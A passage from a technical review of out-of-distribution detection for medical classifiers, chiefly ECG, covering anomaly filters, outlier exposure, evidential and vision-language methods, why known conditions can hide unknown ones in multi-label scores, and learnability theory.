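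Lower thresholds would catch more of the atrial fibrillation, but more unknown rhythms would also trigger an output. Even if each of ten outputs had only a 1 percent false-positive rate and erred independently, about 10 percent of recordings containing only unknown rhythms would receive a false diagnosis ($1 - 0.99^{10}$). A rhythm that resembles a listed one would trigger an output far more often.

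How well an output rejects a new disease depends on the negative examples it learned from. For ST elevation in the nine-condition classifier, those are tracings of the other eight conditions, and none shows an old scar. Koh and Jang (2026), in *SafeECGMatch*, make the most of the negatives they have. They train a detector alongside the classifier, with this loss for a recording whose true condition is $y$:

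$$L = -\log q_y - \min_{l \neq y} \log(1 - q_l)$$

Here $q_l$ is the detector's probability that the recording belongs to condition $l$. The minimum picks out the wrong condition with the highest probability. If a tracing of atrial fibrillation gets 0.3 for ST elevation and 0.02 for every other wrong condition, the second penalty depends only on the 0.3. Training therefore tightens each condition's boundary where it is loosest, but only against other known conditions.

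*SafeECGMatch* also learns from unlabelled recordings, which are plentiful in hospitals and may contain unknown diseases. The classifier gives each of these recordings a provisional label and trains on it only if both the classifier's confidence and a combined score from the classifier and detector are high enough. Without this check, an unknown disease could be labelled as a known one in the training data. The method assumes one diagnosis per recording. If a tracing showed both atrial fibrillation and bundle branch block, the second term of the loss would penalise a correct answer.

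The all-negative rule itself needs no extra data or computation. It will probably miss unknown diseases that resemble known ones, and it can't flag a mixed recording if the classifier correctly detects the known condition, because one output is then positive.

### A filter in front of the classifier

Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and filter its inputs with a second network. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters*, designed such filters for wearable heart monitors. The filter scores how unusual each tracing is and withholds those above a threshold from the classifier, which also saves battery power.

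The filter trains only on admissible recordings, meaning those that the classifier is supposed to handle. These include tracings of every known disease, because a patient with atrial fibrillation, for example, has to pass the filter before the classifier can make the diagnosis. By contrast, the more familiar kind of medical anomaly detection trains on healthy people and flags the sick. The filter's score therefore doesn't show whether a patient is ill, and patients with known diseases should score low.

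**Deep SVDD** (deep support vector data description) learns to map admissible recordings close to a single point. Salehi and colleagues describe the steps. The developer first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each recording into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the recording from the list. The average of these lists becomes the centre $c$. The developer then discards the rebuilding half and trains the compressing half, $\phi$, to minimise

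$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i; W) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l} \lVert W^l \rVert^2$$

where $W^l$ are the weights of layer $l$. The first term pulls the training recordings towards the centre and the second keeps the weights small. A new recording's score is its squared distance from $c$. If the centre is at (2, 1), a tracing that lands at (2.1, 0.9) scores 0.02 and one at (3, 3) scores 5.

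A network can minimise this objective perfectly and still detect nothing. If all the weights are zero and the last layer adds a constant equal to $c$, every recording lands exactly on the centre. The loss is then zero, but so is the score of every unknown disease. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes the usual precautions, which are to remove the added constants from the network and to avoid activation functions with an upper limit, because a unit stuck at its limit acts like a constant. It also proposes a training penalty based on injected noise that makes these restrictions unnecessary.

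*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) identifies two further problems: the centre is roughly estimated rather than optimised, and the method doesn't explain its decisions. A cardiologist who receives a rejected tracing learns only that it lay far from a point in a space of, say, 128 dimensions. A single centre is also poorly suited to a varied set of known conditions. Normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and bundle branch block must all end up near the same point, so training rewards the network for ignoring differences between them, some of which might have helped to reveal a new disease.

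**Autoencoders** can also serve as filters on their own, with the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ as the score, where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt tracing. A network trained only on admissible recordings should rebuild anything else badly. Unlike a classifier's training, an autoencoder's training favours keeping the Q waves, because leaving them out increases the error.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error isn't much larger for unseen diseases than for familiar tracings. Ibrahim and colleagues reduce ten seconds of ECG to 512 time steps of about 20 milliseconds each. A Q wave lasting 40 milliseconds covers two steps per beat, or 20 of the 512 at a pulse of 60, so the error from ordinary noise in the other 96 percent of the tracing can easily exceed the error from the Q wave. An autoencoder may also generalise too well. Ibrahim and colleagues think their autoencoders did poorly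 on unseen diseases because the models rebuilt the subtle abnormalities accurately.

**Masked reconstruction** makes the task harder by hiding part of the input. Ibrahim and colleagues replaced 5 percent of the time steps with random values during training, and trained the network to restore the originals from the surrounding signal. To score a new tracing, the filter hides each step in turn and adds up the errors, which can take hundreds of reconstructions. This should work best on local abnormalities in an otherwise normal tracing. If a disease changes the whole tracing, the surrounding signal is abnormal too, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the method performs poorly in these cases.

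**Normalising flows**, which the previous section applied to a classifier's features, can work on the tracing itself. The reversible network $g$ turns a tracing into a point $z = g(x)$ in a simple distribution, and the probability density of the tracing follows from

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(g(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x} \right|$$

The last term corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. A low density is a sign that $x$ may be unfamiliar. But neighbouring points in any ECG are strongly related, and a flow can assign a high density to a tracing because each short stretch is plausible, even if the whole is not. An old scar can be missed this way, since the slopes and curves around it are individually ordinary.

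Ibrahim and colleagues also tried diffusion models, which add noise to an ECG tracing and then reconstruct it in up to 1,000 steps. The results were weak, which they attribute to the noise leaving the slow components of the ECG largely intact, so that abnormalities remained after reconstruction.

None of these filters needs examples of unknown diseases, but someone must make sure that the training recordings contain no such diseases. Most of the filters can be small. Ibrahim and colleagues allowed at most 512,000 parameters, which take up about half a megabyte as 8-bit numbers, and chose Deep SVDD as the best compromise across their tests.

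A filter can miss an unknown disease that resembles the ones it was trained to accept. When Ibrahim and colleagues withheld heart attacks, the training data still included thickened heart muscle and conduction disorders, both of which can alter the ST segment and the wave after it. The filter learned to accept those alterations, and heart attacks produce similar ones. Each disease added to the classifier's list therefore widens the range of shapes that the filter accepts, which may make the remaining unknown diseases harder to catch. A filter can also reject a known disease recorded on an unfamiliar device.

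### Practising on other rare diseases

Hospitals usually have some recordings of conditions too rare to diagnose automatically. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of 26 common skin conditions, each with at least 100 cases, and 199 rarer ones, some with a single case. A classifier can't learn to name a condition from one photograph, but training on the 199 rarer conditions together might help it recognise when a condition is not one it can name.

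One of the methods they compare is outlier exposure, which dates from 2018. It leaves the classifier's outputs as they are and adds a second term to the training loss:

$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda \left( -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x') \right)$$

The first term is the usual loss for a recording $x$ with known condition $y$. The second is for an outlier $x'$, and is smallest when all $K$ conditions get the same probability. With nine conditions, an outlier that gets 92 percent for one and 1 percent for each of the others adds 4.10 to the loss (before multiplying by $\lambda$), while an even spread adds 2.20. Training therefore pushes the network towards even probabilities for outliers, which makes the maximum-probability score more likely to detect outliers that were not in the training data.

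An abstention class is more direct. The classifier gets one extra output for "none of these", which is trained on the outliers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of methods on plant diseases, calls this an upper bound of sorts on what a detector can achieve, since it assumes that the developer already has labelled examples of the unknowns. Adding a class to a finished classifier also disrupted its learned features, so that version was instead trained from general-purpose weights, whereas outlier exposure can start from the existing classifier.

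Roy and colleagues object that a single abstention class has to hold a jumble of conditions with nothing in common except rarity. Their hierarchical outlier detection loss gives each of the 68 rare conditions in the training set its own output instead, next to the 26 common ones. The probability that a case is an outlier is the sum over those outputs:

$$p(\text{out} \mid x) = \sum_{c \in \text{rare}} p(c \mid x)$$

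The loss has two parts:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(g \mid x)$$

The fine-grained term rewards predicting the exact condition $y$, whether common or rare, while the coarse term rewards only predicting the correct group $g$, known or outlier. Suppose the classifier sees a new skin disease and assigns 1 percent to each of the 68 rare conditions, 20 percent to eczema, and 12 percent across the other common conditions. Eczema is by far the most probable single condition, but the outlier probability, the sum over the rare conditions, is 68 percent.

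The coarse term makes such a result more likely. When the network sees a training case of one rare condition, the fine-grained term raises that condition's output and lowers all the others. The coarse term raises the outputs of all the rare conditions together, which partly offsets the drop in the other rare conditions and leaves some probability for rare conditions in general. The coarse term's weight, $\lambda$, needs to be small. Roy and colleagues got the best detection with $\lambda = 0.1$, while at $\lambda = 1$ the classifier's accuracy on the common conditions fell from 74 to about 51 percent.

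Roy and colleagues used 68 rare conditions for training, 66 others for choosing settings and a further 65 for the test, so the test conditions are unseen, at least by name. The 68 are no longer unknown in any useful sense, because the network has an output for each. The 65 have no such output, but they come from the same clinics and cameras as the 68 and are rare in the same way, so the network has trained on similar cases. That makes the test a fair guide to performance on other rare conditions, but a much weaker one for a disease that is new to medicine or belongs to a group the 68 don't represent. Roy and colleagues point out that their design may also underestimate performance in practice, where some of the 68 would turn up again. Some of their networks also trained on 271,433 unlabelled skin images, which could include the test conditions.

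Adding rare conditions to the training set kept improving detection, with no sign of levelling off, so variety helps. The choice of outliers also matters. In *RODEO* (2025), a detector for head CT scans reached an AUROC of 0.59 with random noise as outliers, 0.62 with everyday photographs, and 0.87 with outliers adapted to the scans. On brain MRI, the gain from adapted outliers was smaller, from 0.69 with photographs to 0.76.

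Outlier exposure may also make a classifier less tolerant of harmless changes in how images look. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that the method reduced accuracy by over 10 percent on everyday images from familiar classes whose appearance had shifted. If the same happened when a hospital changed scanners, the lost accuracy on known conditions could outweigh the benefit of detecting unseen ones.

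These methods need no extra computation after training. They will probably miss unknown diseases that look more like a common condition than like any of the outliers used in training. Mixed recordings are a problem for the versions that use softmax, because a higher outlier probability leaves less for the known condition. Roy and colleagues removed every case with several conditions. The abstention class in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* is a separate yes-or-no output, so in principle it could be positive together with a known disease. For an ECG classifier, this would mean adding a tenth output for "some other abnormality" and including mixed recordings in its training examples.

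### Evidential classifiers

An evidential classifier computes an amount of evidence for each condition and treats a shortage of evidence as uncertainty. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*, built one for photographs of the retina, with nine categories. The network's raw output for each category passes through a function that makes it positive, which gives the evidence $e_k$. Then

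$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

The $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of probabilities is. The larger their sum $S$, the more tightly the distribution concentrates around the prediction $p_k$, and the lower the uncertainty $u$. With nine categories:

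| Evidence | $S$ | Highest probability | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for any category | 9 | 11% | 1.00 |
| 91 for one category | 100 | 92% | 0.09 |
| 45.5 for each of two categories | 100 | 46.5% | 0.09 |

Unlike softmax, this score separates an image that fits none of the known conditions from one that fits them all equally well. But because $u$ depends only on the total evidence, strong evidence for two competing diagnoses gives the same low uncertainty as strong evidence for one, as the last row shows.

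The training loss rewards evidence for the correct category and penalises evidence for the wrong ones. The penalty grows gradually so that the network doesn't settle early in training on reporting no evidence for anything. Wang and colleagues then used images of known conditions to choose the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. This was 0.1158, which means an image needs a total evidence of about 69 to pass. No stage requires images of unknown diseases. In three test sets of known conditions, 8 to 30 percent of the images went to a doctor even though the network had classified them correctly.

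Two analyses dispute that $u$ measures uncertainty due to missing knowledge. Such uncertainty should disappear as training data accumulates, but Shen and Wornell (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, argue that in evidential methods it persists even with infinite data. They consider the methods better understood as energy-based detectors. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) concludes that the values have no quantitative meaning, and that the methods may detect unfamiliar inputs well because detection only requires ranking them. An input with an uncertainty of 0.4 is more suspicious than one with 0.2, but it can't be read as twice as uncertain.

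The criticism fits the training, which penalises wrong evidence only on images of known conditions. Nothing forces the evidence to stay low for a new disease, just as nothing forces the energy to stay high. An unknown disease that shares its main features with a known one should therefore produce high evidence and be accepted as known. The method is fast, needing one run of the network and 0.34 milliseconds per image, but this version gives each image a single diagnosis and a single $u$. Wang and colleagues leave images with several diseases to future work.

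### Comparing an image with descriptions

Image-text models learn from millions of pictures with captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and another does the same for a sentence, and training brings the lists of matching pairs close together. A user can then "build" a classifier by writing down the known diseases, without training anything. Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested whether such a classifier can also tell when none of the descriptions fits. Their main score, maximum concept matching, is

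$$\max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $s_k$ is the similarity between the image and the description of disease $k$, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a low value suggests an unknown disease. The temperature $\tau$ stretches small differences. For two diseases with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25, the score is 0.51 with $\tau = 1$ and 0.99 with $\tau = 0.01$. But this is softmax again, and an image that matches both descriptions badly, at 0.10 and 0.05, gets exactly the same scores.

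Ju and colleagues used the strongest model in each of three fields. The unknowns were close relatives of the known conditions, such as glaucoma for a model given descriptions of healthy eyes and diabetic eye disease, or COVID-19 for one given normal lungs and other pneumonia. With plain disease names, maximum concept matching had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56 for unseen diseases, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Using the largest raw similarity instead gave 0.40, 0.44 and 0.61. Descriptions that added details such as the shape and location of the lesions raised maximum concept matching to between 0.63 and 0.71. A version fine-tuned on 50 examples per known condition did best, at 0.70 to 0.78, but fine-tuning loses the method's main advantage, which is that it needs no training images.

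Far unknowns weren't always easy to detect either. With one set of descriptions, the chest model had an AUROC of about 0.13 for everyday photographs, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models assigned all such photographs to a single category with high confidence.

Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute part of the weakness to compressing a whole image into one list of numbers, on which a small lesion has little effect. Their method also encodes enlarged patches, 4 at one scale and 16 at another, so each image needs 21 encodings instead of one. Earlier methods cut practice outliers from the background, but healthy tissue looks nothing like a disease, so they instead take patches from the edges of known lesions and train on them with outlier exposure.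 On tissue slides, this lowered the false-positive rate to 38 percent, from 51 percent for the best competitor. It is less clear whether patches from the edge of one disease are a good substitute for patches from the middle of another.

*CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) keeps some of the information that maximum concept matching discards. Two images can have the same best match but quite different similarities to the other descriptions. *CLASP* records the similarity to every description at several layers of the image network, adds a compressed version of the image features, and measures the Mahalanobis distance from a single Gaussian fitted to known images. It needs no fine-tuning and no diagnosis for each image, but somebody must still check that the images used for fitting show only known conditions.

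*CLASP* reached an AUROC of 0.88 on tumour slides with one of two image-text models, but the unknown slides differed from the known ones in how laboratories acquired them as well as in what they showed. With the other model, a simple distance measure on the image features did better. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that shifts in meaning, including new diseases, remain difficult. Their chest X-ray test treated healthy lungs and pneumonia as known and other findings as unknown. It worked best with fewer layers, while the tumour slides benefited from more, so the best number of layers may depend on the kind of unknown.

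"Unknown" also has a looser meaning for these models. Glaucoma is unknown to the eye model only because nobody included it in the descriptions, and the model's original training data may well have included captioned pictures of it. A disease also missing from those captions could be harder to detect. For ECGs, the approach would require a model trained on recordings paired with written reports, which Koh and Jang note are often unavailable.

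## Why a known condition can hide an unknown one

The third patient at the clinic has atrial fibrillation and the scar of an old heart attack, and the nine-condition classifier has an output for atrial fibrillation but not for the scar. Many of the methods described so far come from research in which each recording shows either known or unknown conditions, but not both. In theory, these methods should do worse on this patient's tracing than on one with only the scar. The reasons vary by score, and some mixtures should be easier to detect than either condition alone.

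### One confident output

The invented logits below show the effect. The first tracing has clear atrial fibrillation, the second has only the scar, and the last two have both. In mixed tracing A, the scar also makes the classifier slightly less certain that the other eight conditions are absent, but in mixed tracing B it doesn't change those eight outputs. Entropies are in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

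| Tracing | Logits | Largest logit | JointEnergy | Summed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known only | one at 4, eight at −4 | 4 | 4.16 | 0.81 |
| Purely unknown | nine at −3 | −3 | 0.44 | 1.72 |
| Mixed A | one at 3.5, eight at −3 | 3.5 | 3.92 | 1.66 |
| Mixed B | one at 3.5, eight at −4 | 3.5 | 3.67 | 0.85 |

A high JointEnergy means that a tracing looks familiar. If the clinic flags every tracing that scores below 3, it flags the one with only the scar, which scores 0.44, but does not flag either mixed tracing. The largest logit gives the same result with any threshold between −3 and 3.5, because it depends only on the output for atrial fibrillation.

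Adding up the terms for all nine labels doesn't help, because every term in JointEnergy is positive and the total is always larger than the largest logit. With a threshold of 3, a single logit of 2.95 (a probability of 95 percent) lets a tracing pass whatever the other eight outputs are. Mixed A even gets a more familiar score than mixed B, although the scar disturbs more outputs in mixed A, because raising a logit from −4 to −3 counts as slightly more evidence for a known condition. JointEnergy can flag a mixed tracing only if the unknown condition weakens the output for the known one.

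A second known condition makes an unknown one even easier to miss. A tracing with logits of 4 for both atrial fibrillation and right bundle branch block, and −4 for the rest, scores 8.16. An unknown disease could suppress one of those two outputs completely and the tracing would still pass.

Raising the threshold would catch more mixtures, but it would also flag more patients who have only known conditions, starting with those whose condition the classifier recognises weakly. *EDGE*, a training method for multi-label classifiers, addresses a problem found in JointEnergy, which tends to flag known samples whose only labels are rare. For example, a tracing with a logit of 2 for one known condition and −4 for each of the others scores 2.27. The clinic's threshold would flag this patient but pass both mixed tracings.

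Wang and colleagues chose the sum because it worked better than the maximum in their tests. In one test, 43.5 percent of the unknown photographs passed as known with the largest logit, against a third with JointEnergy. But none of those photographs contained a known object. They treat several strong outputs as a sign of a familiar input, which is reasonable for such images but also lets a tracing with both known and unknown conditions pass as known. *Multi-Label Out-of-Distribution Detection via Evidential Learning* also takes either the maximum or the sum over the outputs, but uses evidence instead of logits.

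Summed entropy, by contrast, would flag mixed A, which scores 1.66 against the clinic's threshold of 1.2 nats. A confident "yes" for atrial fibrillation adds only 0.13, so it doesn't cancel the uncertainty in the other eight outputs. Whether a known condition hides an unknown one therefore depends on which score the clinic uses. But summed entropy misses mixed B, because the other eight outputs show no extra uncertainty. Mixed B scores 0.85, close to the known tracing's 0.81.

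### What JointEnergy measures

The table seems hard to reconcile with the result of Zhang and Taneva-Popova, as reported by Mei and colleagues, that JointEnergy is optimal. The formula itself shows one sense in which it is. The probability that condition $i$ is absent is $1 - p_i = 1/(1 + e^{f_i})$. If the labels are independent given the recording, the probability that all of them are absent is the product of these terms:

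$$P(\text{no known condition} \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{1 + e^{f_i}} = e^{-S_{\text{joint}}(x)}$$

JointEnergy is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability that the tracing shows none of the known conditions. In the table, that probability is 1.6 percent for the tracing with only known conditions, 65 percent for the one with only unknown conditions, and 2.0 and 2.5 percent for the two with both. A threshold of 3 flags a tracing when the probability exceeds 5 percent.

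If the probabilities are accurate, no other score is better at ranking recordings by whether they lack every known condition. Wang and colleagues define an unknown input as one that lacks every known condition. When a recording shows only known conditions or only unknown ones, "no known condition is present" and "an unknown condition is present" are equivalent. For the patient with both diseases, the first statement is false and the second is true. The 2 percent for mixed A is correct because the patient does have atrial fibrillation, but it gives no information about the heart attack.

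The independence assumption causes a separate problem, as it does for summed entropy. Suppose the classifier gives normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation 50 percent each, with logits of −4 for the other seven conditions. Multiplying the probabilities that each of the two is absent gives a 25 percent chance of neither, although one must be present. JointEnergy drops to 1.51, and the clinic would flag an ambiguous but entirely known tracing. Mixed recordings don't make the assumption less accurate, because it concerns only the known labels. The optimality result fails for them because it applies to a different task.

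The result also requires the classifier's probabilities to be accurate on unfamiliar recordings, which training does not ensure. If every training recording has at least one of the nine labels, the training data contain no examples of "none of the nine", so the classifier's probability for that outcome is an extrapolation.

Wang and colleagues reach the score by another route. They take the likelihood of a recording, given condition $i$, to be proportional to $1 + e^{f_i}$, multiply these likelihoods across the labels and apply Bayes' rule. This gives

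$$S_{\text{joint}}(x) = \log p(x \mid y_1 = 1, \ldots, y_K = 1) + (K-1) \log p(x) + \text{constant}$$

The second term is useful because it is higher for recordings that resemble the training data. The first term is the likelihood of the recording if *every* condition is present at once. That assumption may be harmless for photographs of objects, but for the ECG classifier it means a patient with a normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and seven other abnormalities. Reading the score as the probability of "none" makes more medical sense and shows more clearly why unknown conditions go undetected when mixed with known ones.

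### The all-negative rule

A rule that reports an unknown condition only when all outputs are negative can't flag a mixed recording unless the classifier misses the known condition. At its strict threshold, the atrial fibrillation output in the system of Elul and colleagues missed 44 percent of the segments with that rhythm. If an unknown condition didn't affect that output and no other output was falsely positive, the rule would flag 44 percent of recordings with atrial fibrillation, whether or not the unknown condition was also present. The flag therefore wouldn't help to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier detected 95 percent of atrial fibrillation, the rule would flag 5 percent of each group. The better the classifier detects known conditions, the fewer mixed recordings the rule flags, and when it does flag one, the report omits the atrial fibrillation.

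This argument is close to a proof, except that an unknown disease may weaken the output for the known condition enough to turn it negative. The rule then flags more mixed recordings than recordings with only known conditions, but the classifier misses the known condition.

### Brief signs in a long recording

Many networks average their features over the whole recording before they compute the logits. Suppose a network divides a ten-second tracing into 20 segments of half a second, and one feature responds to an unlisted rhythm that appears in only one of them. The rhythm raises the feature by 5 in that segment. The feature normally varies between segments with a standard deviation of 1, so the rhythm stands out clearly. Averaging all 20 segments reduces the rise to 0.25. If the segments vary independently, it reduces the standard deviation only to 0.22, so the averaged feature is just 1.1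 standard deviations above normal.

Averaging does not weaken the signal from atrial fibrillation that lasts for the whole tracing, so the classifier's output for it stays high, while the signal from the brief rhythm nearly disappears. Using each feature's highest value instead of its average would preserve the brief rhythm's signal, since the highest value among 20 ordinary segments is typically only about 1.9. However, a single burst of noise would also have a large effect.

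The scar of a heart attack changes every beat, unlike a brief episode. At a pulse of 60, it could raise the feature in ten of the 20 segments. The average would then rise by 2.5, or 11 standard deviations, so averaging would make the scar easier to detect. Dilution mainly affects short episodes in a heart tracing and small lesions in an image.

Dilution can also hide an unknown condition that occurs alone. A brief unknown rhythm in an otherwise normal-looking tracing is diluted just as much as one in a mixture, and the classifier may well call that tracing normal. The dilution happens because the unknown sign takes up little of the recording. In a mixture, though, a known disease that fills the rest of the recording gives the classifier something correct to report.

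Object-detection models locate separate objects within an image, which suggests a way to keep local signs apart. *YolOOD* applies ideas from these models to multi-label OOD detection. But examining regions separately isn't enough if the final score comes from the most familiar region, because the known condition then determines the result, as it does with the largest logit.

### Outputs that do not change

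If atrial fibrillation with a scar produces the same nine outputs as atrial fibrillation alone, every score computed from those outputs is also the same, including the maximum, the sum, the entropy and any other formula. Mixed tracing B comes close to this case, because its logits could just as well belong to a patient with slightly less distinct atrial fibrillation and no scar.

A weaker form of the argument is more realistic. Suppose 100 patients have both atrial fibrillation and a scar. For 80 of them, the classifier's outputs are indistinguishable from those of patients with atrial fibrillation alone, and for the other 20 they are clearly different from those of any known tracing. The best possible score ranks the 20 above every known tracing and does no better than chance on the 80, for an AUROC of 0.6 ($0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5$). If the clinic accepts false alarms on 5 percent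 of the known tracings, it can detect at most 24 of the 100 mixed ones, made up of the 20 with clearly different outputs and 5 percent of the other 80.

Good training tends to let a known condition hide an unknown one. A developer wants the output for atrial fibrillation to be the same whether or not the patient also has a scar, since the rhythm is the same in both cases. The better the network ignores everything irrelevant to its nine labels, the less an unknown condition affects its outputs. Ensembles help only if their members respond to the scar differently from one another.

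The limit applies to the outputs but not necessarily to the features they are computed from. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so with 512 features and nine logits, the features can change in at least 503 independent directions without affecting any logit. A scar could shift the features in one of these directions, where a distance score might detect it but energy and entropy could not. A filter applied to the tracing itself could also use information that the features leave out. The distance score could still miss the scar if an earlier layer removed the signs of it, and the filter could miss it if the scar changes the tracing too little.

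Mei and colleagues try to stop a network from discarding such differences by using spectral normalisation, which limits how much each of the early layers can stretch its input. In a network where each layer adds a correction to its input, this puts a lower limit on how close together two different inputs can end up. If each correction can multiply distances by at most $\alpha$, the distance after $L$ layers, by their formula, is at least $(1 - \alpha)^{L-1}$ times the original. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and nine layers, that is 1/256, so the guarantee is weak, though the typical effect may be stronger. They then compute JointEnergy from the network's outputs, which can still miss a difference preserved in the features.

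### Combinations that look stranger than their parts

An unknown disease can also distort the signs of a known one. Suppose the scar and the atrial fibrillation together produce a tracing for which the logit for atrial fibrillation falls to 1.5 and the other eight rise to −2. JointEnergy is then 2.72, just below the clinic's threshold, and the summed entropy is 3.40 nats, twice that of the scar alone. Both scores flag the mixed tracing, and by entropy it is more suspicious than the tracing with only the scar. Mixtures therefore tend to be harder to detect, but there are exceptions, depending on how the two diseases interact in the recording.

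The same sensitivity causes false alarms when two known conditions appear together for the first time. The classifier's eight conditions other than normal rhythm form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and a training set may have few or no examples of some. If two conditions never occurred together in training, the network may have learned to treat one as evidence against the other. A patient with both might then get logits of 1 for each and −4 for the rest. JointEnergy would be 2.75, so the clinic would flag a patient who has no unknown condition.

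A distance score can flag a patient whose conditions are all known and, at the same threshold, miss another patient's unknown condition. For example, in a space of two features, atrial fibrillation might centre on (4, 0) and right bundle branch block on (0, 4), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. If a patient with both lands at (4, 4), the squared distance to either centre is 16. If a scar, the unknown condition, moves a patient with atrial fibrillation only as far as (4, 1), the squared distance to the nearest centre is 1. Any threshold between 1 and 16 flags the first patient and passes the second.

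In *Multi-Attribute Open Set Recognition*, Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues (2022) studied a related problem in images. Each image had two attributes, such as the shape and colour of a handwritten digit, and either could have a value absent from training. The network had to name the value of each attribute or report it as unknown. They trained some networks on all combinations of the known shapes and colours, and others on images where each shape came in only one colour. With the largest logit as the score, a combined measure of correct naming and correct rejection fell from 76.5 percent with all combinations to 36.0 percent with one colour per shape.

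The decline was mainly in the results for shape. Saranrittichai and colleagues suggest that the network relied on colour, the simpler cue, even when classifying shape. They attribute the poor detection mostly to links between confidence scores that should have been separate. Such a network could miss an unfamiliar digit by giving it a high confidence score because its colour was familiar. It could also raise a false alarm when a familiar digit appeared in a new colour. Training a separate network for each attribute did not prevent the decline. The percentages don't carry over to ECGs, because every image has exactly one shape and one colour, whereas a heart condition can be absent. But the same mechanism could affect ECGs if a known condition nearly always appeared with the same other condition in the training data.

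*CMOOD* (2024), a concept-based method for multi-label OOD detection, points out that new combinations of known concepts could be valid OOD cases, so flagging one is not necessarily a mistake. A hospital might want a person to read such a tracing, because the classifier was not trained on that combination. But the flag is not evidence that the system can recognise an unknown disease.

### Learning from known conditions alone

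A better score might avoid some of these problems, but there are limits on what any method can learn without examples of the unknown. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyses these limits for single-label classifiers. In its set-up, each recording belongs either to one of $K$ known classes or to an extra class for everything unknown, and the training data comes only from the known classes. The problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough of this data, gets arbitrarily close to the best result that its type of model can achieve. It must do so for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration, at a rate that does not depend on the combination.

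Let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ be the average loss of a rule $h$ on known recordings, $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ its average loss on unknown ones, and $\alpha$ the weight on the unknown ones, such as their share of all patients. When that share can take any value, learnability requires the following condition:

$$\inf_h \left[(1-\alpha) R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\right] = (1-\alpha) \inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

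Here "inf" means the lowest value that any available rule can reach or approach. The left side is the best result from one rule for all patients, while the right side allows a different rule for each group. The two sides are equal only if a single rule can come close to the best result for both groups.

Overlap between known and unknown recordings violates this requirement. Suppose an ambiguous pattern could come from atrial fibrillation with or without a scar. It appears in 10 percent of known tracings and 40 percent of unknown ones, and a detector separates all the other tracings perfectly. If unknown tracings make up a tenth of the total, accepting the ambiguous tracings as known gives an error rate of 4 percent, and rejecting them gives 9 percent. If unknown tracings make up half, accepting gives 20 percent and rejecting gives 5 percent. The right choice depends on how common the unknown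 disease is and how often it produces this pattern. Training data from known conditions contains neither fact, so adding more of it can't help.

Fang and colleagues illustrate this with the energy score, trained on 15,000 to 25,000 examples. The detector's risk followed a straight line as $\alpha$ changed, as it must for any rule that does not depend on $\alpha$. Where known and unknown data overlapped, the lowest achievable risk followed a bent line that the detector could not match.

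Even when known and unknown diseases don't overlap, a classifier can't always learn to tell them apart. An unknown disease could lie anywhere outside the known data, including in small gaps within it, and a model of limited capacity can't exclude every gap. For the neural networks that Fang and colleagues analyse, the problem without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital ECG technically meets this requirement, but the number is enormous. Twelve leads sampled 500 times a second for ten seconds give 60,000 values, and if each has 65,536 possible levels, the number of possible tracings has about 289,000 digits. Learning could also require a network large enough to represent almost any division of those tracings into known and unknown.

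The theoretical results are better for far unknowns. If every unknown recording differs from every known one by at least some fixed margin, a suitable method can learn to detect them, and under further mild conditions the nearest-neighbour score is one such method. For near unknowns, Fang and colleagues warn that overlap may make detection unlearnable, and they leave open the theoretical question of when it is feasible.

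These results concern decisions to accept or reject, but using AUROC doesn't avoid the difficulty. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar results for ranking. Suppose half the known tracings show atrial fibrillation and half show right bundle branch block. One unknown disease looks exactly like atrial fibrillation, and another looks exactly like right bundle branch block. A score that ranks atrial fibrillation as more suspicious has an AUROC of 0.75 for the first unknown disease and 0.25 for the second. Reversing the order swaps the two values, and nothing in the known data indicates which order to use.

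Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory highly pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of training data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can vary from case to case. Under the looser requirement, several of the negative results become positive. The ambiguous pattern remains unresolved, though, because no number of recordings of known conditions can supply the missing information about the unknown disease.

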